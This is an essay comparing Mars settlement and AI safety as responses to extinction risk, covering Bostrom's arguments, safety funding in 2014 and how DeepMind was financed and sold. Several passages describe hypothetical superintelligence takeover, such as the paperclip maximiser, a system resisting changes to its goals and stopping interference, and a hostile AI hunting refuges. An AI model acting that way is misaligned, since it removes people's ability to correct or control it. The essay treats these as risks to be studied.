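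The planets line up for the journey only once every 26 months, or about 46 times a century. Musk told Andersen that the settlement could be finished within a century, but more than 2,000 giant ships would have to leave each time. He expected a small city by 2040. That schedule was optimistic. In 2014 he gave CNBC a timeline of 10 or 12 years for the first crew, and that time has passed without anyone going.

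Timing may be a bigger problem for Mars as a refuge from AI than anything Hassabis said. On Musk's 2014 timetable, Mars would not be self-sufficient until the early twenty-second century, so the two-planet column of the table applies only from then. If dangerous AI arrives earlier, the settlement will be a small base that needs regular deliveries from Earth, and it will die with Earth or soon after, whether or not the AI follows it to Mars. Musk drew the opposite lesson in 2023, when he told Isaacson that AI made getting to Mars "far more pressing". That makes sense if a crash programme could produce a self-sufficient city in a few decades, but his own arithmetic suggests that it couldn't.

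Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, doubt that even a century would be enough to build a self-sustaining settlement on Mars. They began the research for *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts for space settlement and ended as sceptics. Nobody knows whether people can conceive, carry and raise healthy children in Martian gravity, which is a little over a third of Earth's. Martian soil contains toxic salts called perchlorates. The most ambitious sealed habitat yet built, Biosphere 2 in Arizona, held eight people for two years in the early 1990s, and its managers had to pump in extra oxygen. The Weinersmiths want decades of research before people settle in space, followed by a large settlement instead of a series of small, vulnerable ones.

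They also note that after a nuclear war or severe climate change, Earth would still be a far easier place to live than Mars, since it would have breathable air, liquid water, a magnetic field and the remains of an industrial civilisation. This counts against the backup argument. So does the example of Antarctica, which is much more hospitable than Mars and much cheaper to reach, yet, as another commenter on Practical Ethics noted, has no colony that can even support itself economically.

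### Refuges on Earth

If Earth would still be a better place to live than Mars after a catastrophe, a bunker might be a better backup than a settlement on Mars. Researchers had been discussing this idea for years. Nick Beckstead, then also at the Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed it in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2014). He describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover in a way nobody outside could.

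A purpose-built refuge is less likely to save humanity than it might seem, because Earth already has many accidental refuges. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, which typically carried crews of over 100 and could stay underwater for more than 90 days. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology and rarely meet anyone who might infect them. A purpose-built refuge would be decisive only if a disaster killed all these people but spared the refuge, or if it left them unable to rebuild.

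Beckstead finds few disasters that would leave the people in a refuge as the only survivors. Earthquakes and hurricanes do too little damage. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war would kill mostly through hunger, and some people outside the refuge would probably have food. The best candidates are a pandemic designed to kill everyone and a "cobalt bomb", a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lasting radiation, but he doubts that either would work. He puts runaway AI in a category he calls "overkill", alongside alien invasion, because such powerful hostile forces could easily destroy any survivors.

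Mars would be safer than a bunker in some of these cases. Beckstead's overkill scenarios also include a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that consumes the biosphere and a physics experiment that destroys the planet. A settlement tens of millions of miles away might well survive both. But these are among the more speculative risks, and a well-stocked shelter would protect people from famine or nuclear winter about as well, at a tiny fraction of the price. Beckstead quotes a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny, who suggested that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. Matheny also cited the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a refuge with as few as 100 people could significantly improve humanity's chances. Musk's figure for Mars is ten thousand times larger, mainly because Martian settlers would have to manufacture everything that keeps them alive, while people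 leaving a bunker could breathe the air and plant crops.

*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) considers underground and space refuges together. It recommends isolation, self-sufficiency and "surface-independence", which is roughly the ability to keep going whatever happens on Earth's surface. A Mars settlement would be very isolated, but it would be far from self-sufficient for as long as it depended on cargo ships.

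Sandberg gives the best defence of Mars in this comparison. An article in *The Economist* had dismissed Musk's fear of extinction as "claptrap" because diseases and wars don't kill everyone. Sandberg replies that a disaster that wrecks civilisation without killing everyone would leave the survivors much more exposed to the next one, and that people keep inventing new dangers. Work on nuclear security or vaccines addresses one threat at a time, while a refuge might help against threats that nobody has thought of. In the discussion below the post, he also argues that sealed habitats developed for Mars would make great refuges on Earth. He concludes that space refuges are "not crazy", but that it is unclear whether they are the best use of the money.

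That verdict seems fair for Mars as general insurance, but it gives little support to Mars as insurance against AI. A refuge is useful mainly because it can work even when nobody knows what the disaster will be, but a hostile superintelligence could learn exactly where the refuge was and account for it in its plans.

### Could settling space add to the danger?

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make extinction more likely. Any technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Settlements on different worlds would have no common government and might grow apart and become enemies. Deudney also expects space settlement to weaken the restraints on dangerous technologies, since no authority could easily enforce them across the solar system. If governments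 on Earth agreed to limit AI, a city on Mars would be an obvious place to evade the limits.

In the model, Deudney's argument means that the settlement itself raises A. With L at 5% and A at 10%, the settlement does more harm than good if it pushes A above about 14.3%. If A starts at 0.1%, the threshold is about 4.9%. Nobody has a serious estimate of how much a settlement would raise A, so the argument is inconclusive. Deudney is most convincing about the long run. Settlers who needed spare parts from Earth would be very foolish to attack it, but that restraint would disappear once they could live without Earth, which is also when the settlement would start to work as a backup.

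Another worry is how belief in the backup affects people on Earth. Musk has described his aim as getting civilisation past the "Great Filters", the hypothetical obstacles that stop most civilisations from spreading through space. Scientific American's *Why Elon Musk’s ‘Fork in the Road’ Is Really a Dead End* criticises this survivalist outlook because its supporters use it to justify escalating technology at any cost. An AI developer who thinks humanity could survive on Mars might also take bigger risks on Earth. That is speculation, and Musk could not easily justify such risks this way, because he says that AI would follow people to Mars.

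*The Economist* went further and called it "ignoble" to hide from extinction, arguing that the best and brightest ought to share Earth's risks. Sandberg persuasively answers that nobody thinks badly of Japanese villagers who move uphill to avoid the next tsunami, and that the first people on Mars would be in much more danger than those who stayed on Earth.

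## Why might AI matter more than spaceflight?

Even if a settlement on Mars offered poor protection against AI, it could still be the best thing for a founder to work on. Musk told PBS in 2007 that he favoured a spacefaring future because it would be exciting, and that reason holds whether or not an AI could follow people to Mars. A founder who wanted to rank AI above spaceflight therefore needed more than Hassabis's objection to the backup argument.

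Four arguments could support the claim that AI matters more than spaceflight, though people often conflate them. First, AGI might solve other problems, including rocketry. Second, whoever or whatever controls the first superintelligence might decide what happens in space. Third, the future might be so long that making it safer matters far more than reaching it sooner. Fourth, so few people worked on AI safety in the early 2010s that an extra dollar might have had an unusually large effect there.

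### Leverage

When Hassabis pitched DeepMind to venture capitalists in 2010, the business plan was first to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else. "People were quite confused," he recalled at Stanford in June 2026, as McDowell (2026) reports. By "everything else" he meant the big questions in science, such as the nature of time. There were too many to answer in one lifetime, so he wanted to build a tool that would help with all of them. He repeated this plan in a lecture at the University of Oxford (2016). At a Google event in about 2015, he compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme, according to IBTimes UK.

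The general argument predates DeepMind. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) predicted that the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology people can already foresee. His examples include an end to ageing, weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, and space travel with self-reproducing interstellar probes. On this view, spaceflight is one of many things AGI would deliver.

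Suppose, for illustration, that a Martian city needs a century of work at the present pace, and that AGI arrives after 40 years and makes everything go ten times faster. The remaining 60 years of work then take six, so the city opens in year 46. Doing an extra ten years' worth of rocket engineering now would bring the opening forward by one year, while AGI arriving ten years earlier would bring it forward by nine.

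If AGI takes 150 years, though, the Mars city will be built before it arrives, and rockets will have been the right thing to work on. The tenfold speed-up is also optimistic. AGI couldn't shorten the 26 months between launch windows, and it would still take years to find out whether children grow up healthy in Martian gravity.

Hassabis's best evidence is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures in some fifty years of laboratory work. DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict about 200 million and released them for free, and Hassabis says that three million researchers now use AlphaFold. But protein folding came with a clear objective and a database of known answers, and much of the work of settling Mars has neither. An AGI would by definition be able to handle such problems, but AlphaFold shows only how AI might solve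 problems in other fields, not that it can solve all of them.

Leverage is also an argument for building AGI, and it only works if the AGI does what people want.

### Order

Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no rival and be able to bring about almost any outcome and stop anyone who interfered. If so, its goals would determine whether people spread through space, machines do it instead, or nobody does. His example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, so machines spread through space without people.

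He also gave a reason to think the outcome would be permanent. A superintelligence with a friendly top goal would keep it, because adopting a different goal would make it less likely to achieve its current one. By the same reasoning, an unfriendly superintelligence would keep its goal too. Engineers can build a better rocket after one explodes, but people might not get a second chance to build a friendly superintelligence.

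The order in which technologies arrive therefore matters. Bostrom argued that superintelligence, if it comes first and goes well, can help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas people who get nanotechnology first have to survive both. Similarly, people who settle Mars before superintelligence arrives still have to face it later, and the distance would give them little protection. If they come through superintelligence safely first, they can settle Mars with its help.

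This argument depends on the first system being "unrivalled". Bostrom thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, which would give the first system an enormous lead. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that investigated the subject in 2015, was much less sure. It pointed out that chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. It also thought that narrower systems, which might propose scientific experiments but lack strategic ability, could change the world before any general system existed.

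If many AI systems with different owners improve gradually, no single system will decide the future of space. The owner of the cheapest rockets might then have a lot of influence, and the case for ranking AI first would be weaker. Some of that case would remain, because several powerful AI systems could still decide the future of space between them.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with a calculation that seems to favour getting into space as fast as possible:

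1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer.
3. The supercluster could therefore support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated human lives in each century.
4. A century has about three billion seconds, so every second of delay loses roughly 10²⁹ potential lives.

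Even if there are no simulated people and ten billion biological humans live around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

It looks as though nothing could be more urgent than speed. Bostrom concludes the opposite, because a delay loses only the first part of the future and extinction loses all of it. He says that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He doesn't spell out the sum, but it is short. Let the settled future last T years, all equally good, and let p be the chance of reaching it. The expected number of good years is p × T. Raising p by a small amount Δp adds Δp × T good years, and a delay of d years costs p × d. The two balance when

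d = T × Δp ÷ p.

If T is a billion years and Δp is 0.01, d is 10 million years when p is 1 and longer when p is smaller.

The figure of 10³⁸ lives shows how much is at stake, but the comparison between speed and safety depends only on how long the future lasts, and it holds under much more modest assumptions than Bostrom's. If the future lasted only 10,000 years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of at least a century, which is as long as Musk expected the whole Martian city to take.

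The conclusion depends on some assumptions. Bostrom addresses it mainly to total utilitarians, who think an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so that creating a happy life counts as well as saving one. He says other views support the same conclusion if they add up welfare across people and don't discount the future. He allows for "some degree" of discounting, but the rate has to be low. At a steady 1% a year, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth only about as much as avoiding a one-year delay.

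The future also has to be long, so the danger must eventually pass. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction in every century forever, it could expect to last only about 10,000 years. Finally, people must be able to reduce the risk, because there is no reason to work on a danger that nobody can affect, however large it is.

Many people cite "Astronomical Waste" on how bad extinction would be, although the "waste" in its title is the value lost through delay. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry of the same name suggests the term "astronomical stakes" for the value lost through failure.

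The paper compares safety with speed, so it counts against trying to reach Mars ten years sooner for its own sake, but it doesn't by itself rank AI above spaceflight. A settlement that worked as a backup would also reduce existential risk. If it cut the risk by four percentage points, roughly as in the illustrative model of two planets, it would be worth more than 40 million years of delay by Bostrom's reasoning. To put AI first, a founder also has to claim that a dollar spent on AI safety removes more risk than a dollar spent on the settlement. Ord's estimates support the view that the AI risk is large, but they don't show that money can reduce it.

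### If only existing people count

Many people don't think that failing to create someone harms anyone. A "person-affecting" view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. Considering this view in 2003, Bostrom wrote that extinction would be bad because it would cut about 40 years from each of roughly six billion lives, and he put it in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would still be very important, but it would no longer dominate everything else.

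One complication, he added, was that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy what superintelligence could provide, including much longer lives. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. Speed matters a great deal for those people, because they could die of old age if caution delayed superintelligence.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the years of life superintelligence could add against the risk that it kills everyone. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence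 added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would fall to about 33%.

The 97% figure is only about averages. Few people would accept a 97% chance of dying this afternoon for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom then gives less weight to distant years and allows for waiting while safety research improves the odds. With these changes, the best delay in his basic timing model is usually no more than a few years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In what appears to be his own reply on the LessWrong page *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom declines to endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and treats it as one possible voice in a "moral parliament".

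The choice between these views makes little difference to whether AI ranks above spaceflight. A Martian city that takes a century to become self-sufficient would do little to protect people alive today, whereas superintelligence might kill or save many of them. Someone who cares only about existing people therefore has an even stronger reason to put AI ahead of a backup settlement on Mars, though perhaps also a reason to want AI sooner.

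### Neglect

Very little money went into AI safety in these years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised about $1.66 million between March 2013 and February 2014, including gifts in kind, according to its *2013 in Review* (2014). The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 of it, Thiel $250,000 and Tallinn $100,000. In April 2014 MIRI had three full-time researchers working on its central problem. Two researchers started that month, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), and they were probably among the three.

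AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organisations working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligence spent $1.75 million in total in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. This figure excludes mainstream computer science that might have helped, such as work on proving that programs behave as intended.

SpaceX took in about $1 billion in 2014, more than 500 times what was spent on AI safety work, according to Fox Business' *How Profitable Is SpaceX, Really?*, which cites internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013) reports that NASA had paid the company $858 million by the end of its 2012 financial year. Under a 2008 contract, NASA was to pay SpaceX $1.6 billion for 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station. That is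 about $133 million per flight, enough to fund 76 years of AI safety work at the 2014 rate. In September 2014 NASA awarded SpaceX another contract, worth up to $2.6 billion, to carry astronauts.

Comparing AI safety spending with SpaceX's revenue of about $1 billion a year somewhat overstates the funding for settling Mars, because SpaceX's customers were paying for deliveries. Its operating profit in 2014 was apparently about 0.2% of revenue, or $2 million, which is close to what the whole AI safety field spent. Still, the revenue paid for rockets and experienced engineers that a Mars mission would need, and AI safety had no comparable source of revenue.

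The shortage was in safety research, not in AI as a whole. The US National Science Foundation alone put about $195 million into the branch of computing that includes AI in 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. Companies had also begun bidding for researchers such as Hinton. This argument therefore doesn't support starting another AI company.

Neglect matters because donors usually fund the best opportunities in a field first, so later dollars achieve less. If we assume, as a simplification, that every doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the importance of the problem divided by the money already going to it. If AI safety and spaceflight were equally important and equally easy to make progress on, the next dollar in 2014 would have done about 570 times as much good in AI safety. Even if spaceflight were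 a hundred times more important, that dollar would still have done more good in AI safety.

This probably exaggerates the advantage, because a very small field can have trouble spending money well. MIRI said in 2014 that it had several possible hires if it could afford them, and about 25 past workshop participants who had performed well. But it was asking for $1.7 million at the time, so it wasn't impartial. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, an essay from about 2016, doubted that the field needed much more money, and noted that Bostrom's new strategy centre seemed to have enough for the rest of the year.

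The advantage also shrinks as people act on it, so a founder can't use the budgets of 2014 to justify a donation today. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Bostrom wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventually colonising space would outweigh any effect on its timing. This reasoning should worry a reader because it can give enormous weight to tiny probabilities. With 10³⁸ lives at stake, a one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving them is worth 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people who have ever lived. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imagined unarmed mugger who promises an absurdly large reward for your wallet. If a big enough promise always makes up for a small enough probability, you should hand over the wallet even though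 he will almost certainly not keep his promise.

The best reply is that the case for AI safety doesn't need such numbers. Suppose that $1 billion of research would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A gift of $100,000 would then lower it by one in a million. About seven billion people were alive in 2014, so the gift would save 7,000 of them in expectation, at roughly $14 each, without counting anyone in the future. People act on one-in-a-million chances when they fasten a seat belt.

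The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that $1 billion would buy a percentage point. In 2014, nobody knew whether it would or had a good way to find out.

### Could anyone work on it that early?

Critics doubted that useful work could be done so far in advance, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. MIRI's *Groundwork AI safety engineering* (2014) cites two precedents for early work. Researchers studied covert channels, which are hidden routes for leaking information from a computer system, decades before anyone found one in real use, and cryptographers were already preparing for quantum computers. MIRI admitted it didn't know whether early work on AGI would be as productive, but argued that nobody should rule that out before trying some basic research.

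Examples of successful early research are easy to find, since few people remember the early research that came to nothing. Unlike rocket engineers, AI safety researchers in 2014 also had to guess what kind of system they were preparing for, and some of their work would be useless if they guessed wrong about AGI. According to AI Impacts, MIRI's research agenda that year put little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind Hinton's 2012 result.

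Open Philanthropy listed many such uncertainties. It also sought sophisticated arguments against preparing, including from senior computer scientists, and found most of them unconvincing. It concluded that extreme uncertainty, together with plausible danger and very large stakes, favoured preparation. That seems right for a field spending $1.75 million a year, because it is reasonable to spend a few million dollars finding out whether a problem is workable, even if it might not be. The same reasoning would have been a poor argument for moving SpaceX's whole budget to AI safety.

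### Why not do both?

A civilisation can have more than one mission. It would be foolish to stop building rockets because AI was more important, and the neglect argument does not require it. If every doubling of spending on a mission does equal good, the best split between two missions is proportional to their importance. Someone who thinks spaceflight matters ten times as much as AI safety should want to spend ten dollars on spaceflight for every dollar on AI safety. The split in 2014 was closer to 570 to one, so a belief in pursuing several missions was a reason to move some money to AI safety.

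Founders can divide their money between causes more easily than their working time. By 2012 Musk had spent a decade learning how to build rockets and had no comparable expertise in AI. Even if AI mattered more, he might have done more good by staying at SpaceX and giving money to AI safety than by changing careers. Hassabis had the opposite background, with training in computer science and neuroscience but no experience building rockets.

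### Whom does the ranking flatter?

The claim that AI is the most important thing in the world is suspicious when it comes from people who build AI. Hassabis says he has thought so since he was a teenager, so he is too committed to the view to be a detached witness. The belief also helps a company raise money and recruit. Safety organisations benefit from it too. MIRI, for example, was asking donors to fund research that it described as its highest-value work. SpaceX benefits in the same way from the claim that people must become multiplanetary.

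But some evidence points the other way. Bostrom was on an academic fellowship when he published both of his papers, seven years before DeepMind existed. When Musk said in 2014 that AI would chase people to Mars, he weakened the sales pitch for his own rockets. Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, but according to *Book review*, Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

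Hassabis was probably sincere, but sincere people can overrate their own work. That possibility is a good reason to distrust an insider's confidence that AGI is close or that it will go well, since outsiders can't easily check either claim. It gives little reason to reject Bostrom's comparison of speed with safety, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

### Build it, slow it down or make it safe?

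Two people can agree that AI matters more than anything else and still want opposite things done about it. In 2003, Bostrom published two papers that bear on what to do. *Astronomical Waste* makes reducing existential risk priority "one, two, three and four" for utilitarians, while *Ethical Issues* recommends developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". The two are consistent only because he thought an early superintelligence would protect people from other dangers, so a long wait could add to the total risk.

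In his 2026 paper, Bostrom summarises a model by Binder (2021) in which people should delay superintelligence as long as safety research reduces the risk of launching it faster than other dangers accumulate. For example, waiting is clearly worthwhile if a year of research lowers the chance of disaster at launch from 20% to 18% and the year's other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction, but it only adds danger if research has stalled.

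People who disagree about these rates reach very different conclusions from the same ranking. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think disaster is almost certain with anything like current methods, and want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. For a founder in 2012, paying for safety research, campaigning against AGI and buying shares in DeepMind would each have been consistent with ranking AI first.

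## Why did investors who feared AI pay to build it?

In 2009 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman the next year, gave a lecture predicting that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and might do things people couldn't control. Mallaby told the podcaster Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that this lecture led to the company's founding. In the video of the lecture, Legg smiles as he describes the threat. When someone in the audience objects that he hasn't offered a remedy, he giggles and repeats the question: "How do we stop it?" Mallaby's explanation is that people find their own annihilation absurd, and that absurdity is close to humour.

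*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) may describe the same talk, which Legg had given two days earlier. He spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on the afternoon of Halloween 2009, and his last slide set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Mallaby gives a later date, so he may mean a different lecture. Either way, Legg was talking in public about how superintelligence might go wrong a year before DeepMind existed.

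The people who financed DeepMind had heard warnings about AI. Thiel was funding the Singularity Summit, Tallinn had spent most of a year reading Yudkowsky, and Musk had heard about the risks from Hassabis over lunch. But they didn't all invest for the same reason, and Thiel, who made the first large investment, doesn't seem to have been very worried about AI.

### Thiel's unpopular bet

Hassabis and Legg found it hard to raise money. Before Thiel, the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that there was "a deeply religious aspect to AGI". But Legg knew the futurists around the Singularity Summit. According to *Book review*, a Substack review of Mallaby's biography, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel.

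Hassabis spoke at the summit in August 2010. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, describes him stalling for a moment before he said "AGI". He told the audience that some researchers had tried to build it by writing down all the rules of thought, which hadn't worked. Others were trying to copy the brain's wiring, which he compared to studying Microsoft Excel by taking a computer apart and watching the transistors. He proposed copying the brain's general methods instead, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep.

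The lecture was mostly an excuse to meet Thiel. Hassabis spoke to him at Thiel's party, where he began by talking about chess and won a second meeting. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised in this round.

Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because so few people agreed with it, according to the LessWrong *Book review*. Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm, argued for DeepMind when most investors thought AI was a dead end, and Thiel encouraged such bets by giving his partners autonomy, according to Shortform's summary of Mallaby in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026). DeepMind's location in the UK made it look even less promising, and Thiel said that investing in AI there was like investing in Cambodia, according to a third review, also titled *Book review*.

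Thiel also wanted the technology. At the 2009 summit he said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, since the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. He said a robot uprising worried him less. He was also supporting Yudkowsky's institute, so he can't have thought the danger was nonsense. But his fear of delay was reason enough to fund an AGI company, whether or not he thought investing would make AI safer.

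### Tallinn's 1% and Musk's $5 million

Tallinn is the investor we would most expect to have had such a theory, but he invested later than people often assume. He called the claim in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* "moderately misleading" because he had not invested in the first round. His fund invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind.

Tallinn probably invested in DeepMind because he wanted a say in how the company handled the danger of AI. He had been giving money to AI safety since 2009, and he also became an adviser to the company. But this is an inference from what he did, since Tallinn doesn't give his reason for investing in his comment, and an investor who only wanted a profit might also have advised the company.

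Musk's reason is much better documented. Isaacson writes that Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind soon after the lunch with Hassabis, as a way to monitor the company. That account dates from 2023, but Musk had said much the same on CNBC on 17 June 2014. He said he had invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, another AI company, "not from the standpoint of actually trying to make any investment return" but because he liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on", as Entrepreneur quoted him the next day.

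By then Google had bought DeepMind and Musk had made money on his shares, so he had some reason to describe the investment as public-spirited, but his behaviour supports that description. Metz and colleagues report that he had an informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run, and that he broke it for DeepMind. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Elon Musk interested in AI safety* pointed out at the time that DeepMind and Vicarious were his only investments outside Tesla, SpaceX and the solar-panel company SolarCity. If he had only wanted good returns, it would be odd for both exceptions to be AI companies.

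### The case for influence from inside

DeepMind's founders believed that because they understood the risks, they were in a unique position to protect the world from them. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he didn't see this as "a contradictory position", since the goal was to reduce the downsides of the technology without stopping or pausing it. For an investor, the argument goes roughly like this:

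1. Somebody will probably build AGI whether or not I pay for it.
2. It will go better if the people who get there first take the danger seriously.
3. DeepMind's founders take it seriously.
4. As a shareholder, I can find out what they are doing and persuade them to be more careful.
5. So I should buy shares.

Legg's lecture is decent evidence for step 3. Step 1 was shaky in 2010, when hardly anyone would pay for AGI research, but became much more plausible over the next three years as large companies started competing for AI researchers. An investor's influence fell over the same period. When DeepMind had nobody else to turn to, Thiel could have demanded almost anything, and his money made a large difference to whether the company existed. By the time Musk could reasonably say that someone else would pay if he didn't, DeepMind no longer depended on any one investor.

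The main problem is step 4. The other shareholders can outvote someone with 1% of the votes. Startup investors usually receive regular reports, but they also commonly agree in advance that a large enough majority can force everyone to sell. Information is also only useful to someone who can act on it, and Musk admitted on CNBC that he didn't know what to do about the dangers he was watching for.

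Readers on LessWrong noticed this within days. One wrote that DeepMind was doing standard AI research, not safety engineering, and that Musk's good intentions wouldn't improve the results of his investment. Another couldn't see how investing would help Musk keep an eye on AI, but guessed that the companies might tell shareholders things they wouldn't tell anyone else. A more hopeful reader thought Musk's interest was progress, because he might now act on a critical report about DeepMind if one reached him.

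Investing in an AI company could also bring AGI closer, leaving everyone less time to work out how to make it safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind has a 10% chance of building AGI first, and that whoever builds it first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A worried investor's money raises DeepMind's chance of being first to 11%, and his advice lowers its chance of causing a catastrophe to 19%. Because his advice helps only if DeepMind is first, the total risk falls only slightly, from 20% to 0.11 × 19% + 0.89 × 20% = 19.89%. Lost time would raise the risk whoever builds AGI first, and if it adds more than 0.11 percentage points to the total, the investor has made a catastrophe more likely.

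An investor could also treat the shares purely as a way to make money for safety research. According to Hodson, DeepMind's early investors made a 5,000% return, which would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £71 million, enough to fund the whole AI safety field at its 2014 rate for more than sixty years. This version of the argument doesn't need step 4, but it requires the investor to give the profits away and to be fairly sure that the research they fund does more good than the company does harm.

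### How DeepMind came up for sale

Thiel was the first of the three to drop out, declining to put in more money in late 2012. The LessWrong reviewer understands why he found DeepMind too expensive by then, but finds his complaint that it was "too mainstream" bizarre. The complaint makes more sense given Hinton's auction, which happened around the same time. If Thiel had invested because nobody else would, he no longer had that reason after the auction. This is a weakness in relying on a contrarian to look after a dangerous technology, since he is likely to lose interest just as it starts to work.

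Isaacson says Musk told Google's Larry Page about DeepMind a few weeks after the lunch with Hassabis, and both the LessWrong and the Substack reviews call this bragging. The Substack reviewer thinks it brought DeepMind to Google's attention. The LessWrong reviewer says only that it was "possibly important", which seems closer to what the evidence supports. Google could easily have noticed DeepMind anyway, because DeepMind was hiring quickly and had briefly bid against Google for Hinton. Page also saw a demonstration of DeepMind's system teaching itself to play Atari games such as *Breakout*, and Metz and colleagues give this as the reason for his interest. Still, Musk had bought shares in DeepMind because he was worried, and one of the first things he did was tell the head of the company best able to buy it.

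Accounts differ on whether Hassabis had to sell. Hodson writes that he didn't, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. The Substack review says that salaries were rising fast, that Thiel couldn't or wouldn't provide enough money, and that Hassabis hated spending half his time fundraising in California. Metz and colleagues put more weight on the competition for researchers. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous, but he changed his mind when he saw what large companies would pay.

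These accounts fit together if DeepMind had enough cash for the next year or so but not for a long contest with Google. The LessWrong reviewer thinks that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. A games business would have struggled to match that. (The same reviewer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later managed to raise enough money as independent companies, so it was possible, though hard.)

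### Zuckerberg, Page and the closet

Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did, and there are three explanations for why it lost. Metz and colleagues say that Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't accept the founders' conditions on how Facebook could use the technology. According to Mallaby's biography, Facebook lost because Zuckerberg didn't rank AI above virtual reality or 3D printing. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Hassabis had used Facebook to get a better deal from Google, and that he respected him for it (Business Insider, *Mark Zuckerberg gives props to DeepMind's CEO*, 2024).

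All three could be true. Hassabis may have decided early on that Zuckerberg was the wrong owner and kept him bidding anyway. The virtual reality story flatters Hassabis because it presents him as choosing his mission over money. Zuckerberg's version is a little embarrassing for him, which makes it easier to believe, but it also gives him a graceful explanation for losing.

If Hassabis did reject Zuckerberg for ranking AI too low, he was using the ranking as a test of who should own DeepMind. Page passed easily. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company, according to Hodson. But Page was dismissive when Musk raised the dangers of AI with him. A buyer can think that AI matters more than anything else without fearing it, so the test helped find an owner who would pay for the research but did little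 to ensure that he would be cautious.

According to Isaacson, Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google was planning to buy DeepMind, which is surprisingly late. Metz and colleagues report that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company by the end of 2012, and Hodson says that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. If these dates are right, Musk had paid $5 million to keep an eye on DeepMind but did not learn for months, perhaps a year, that it might be sold. Isaacson describes him as dismayed when he heard, which suggests he had not known, though he may have known about Google's interest earlier and become alarmed only when a deal was close.

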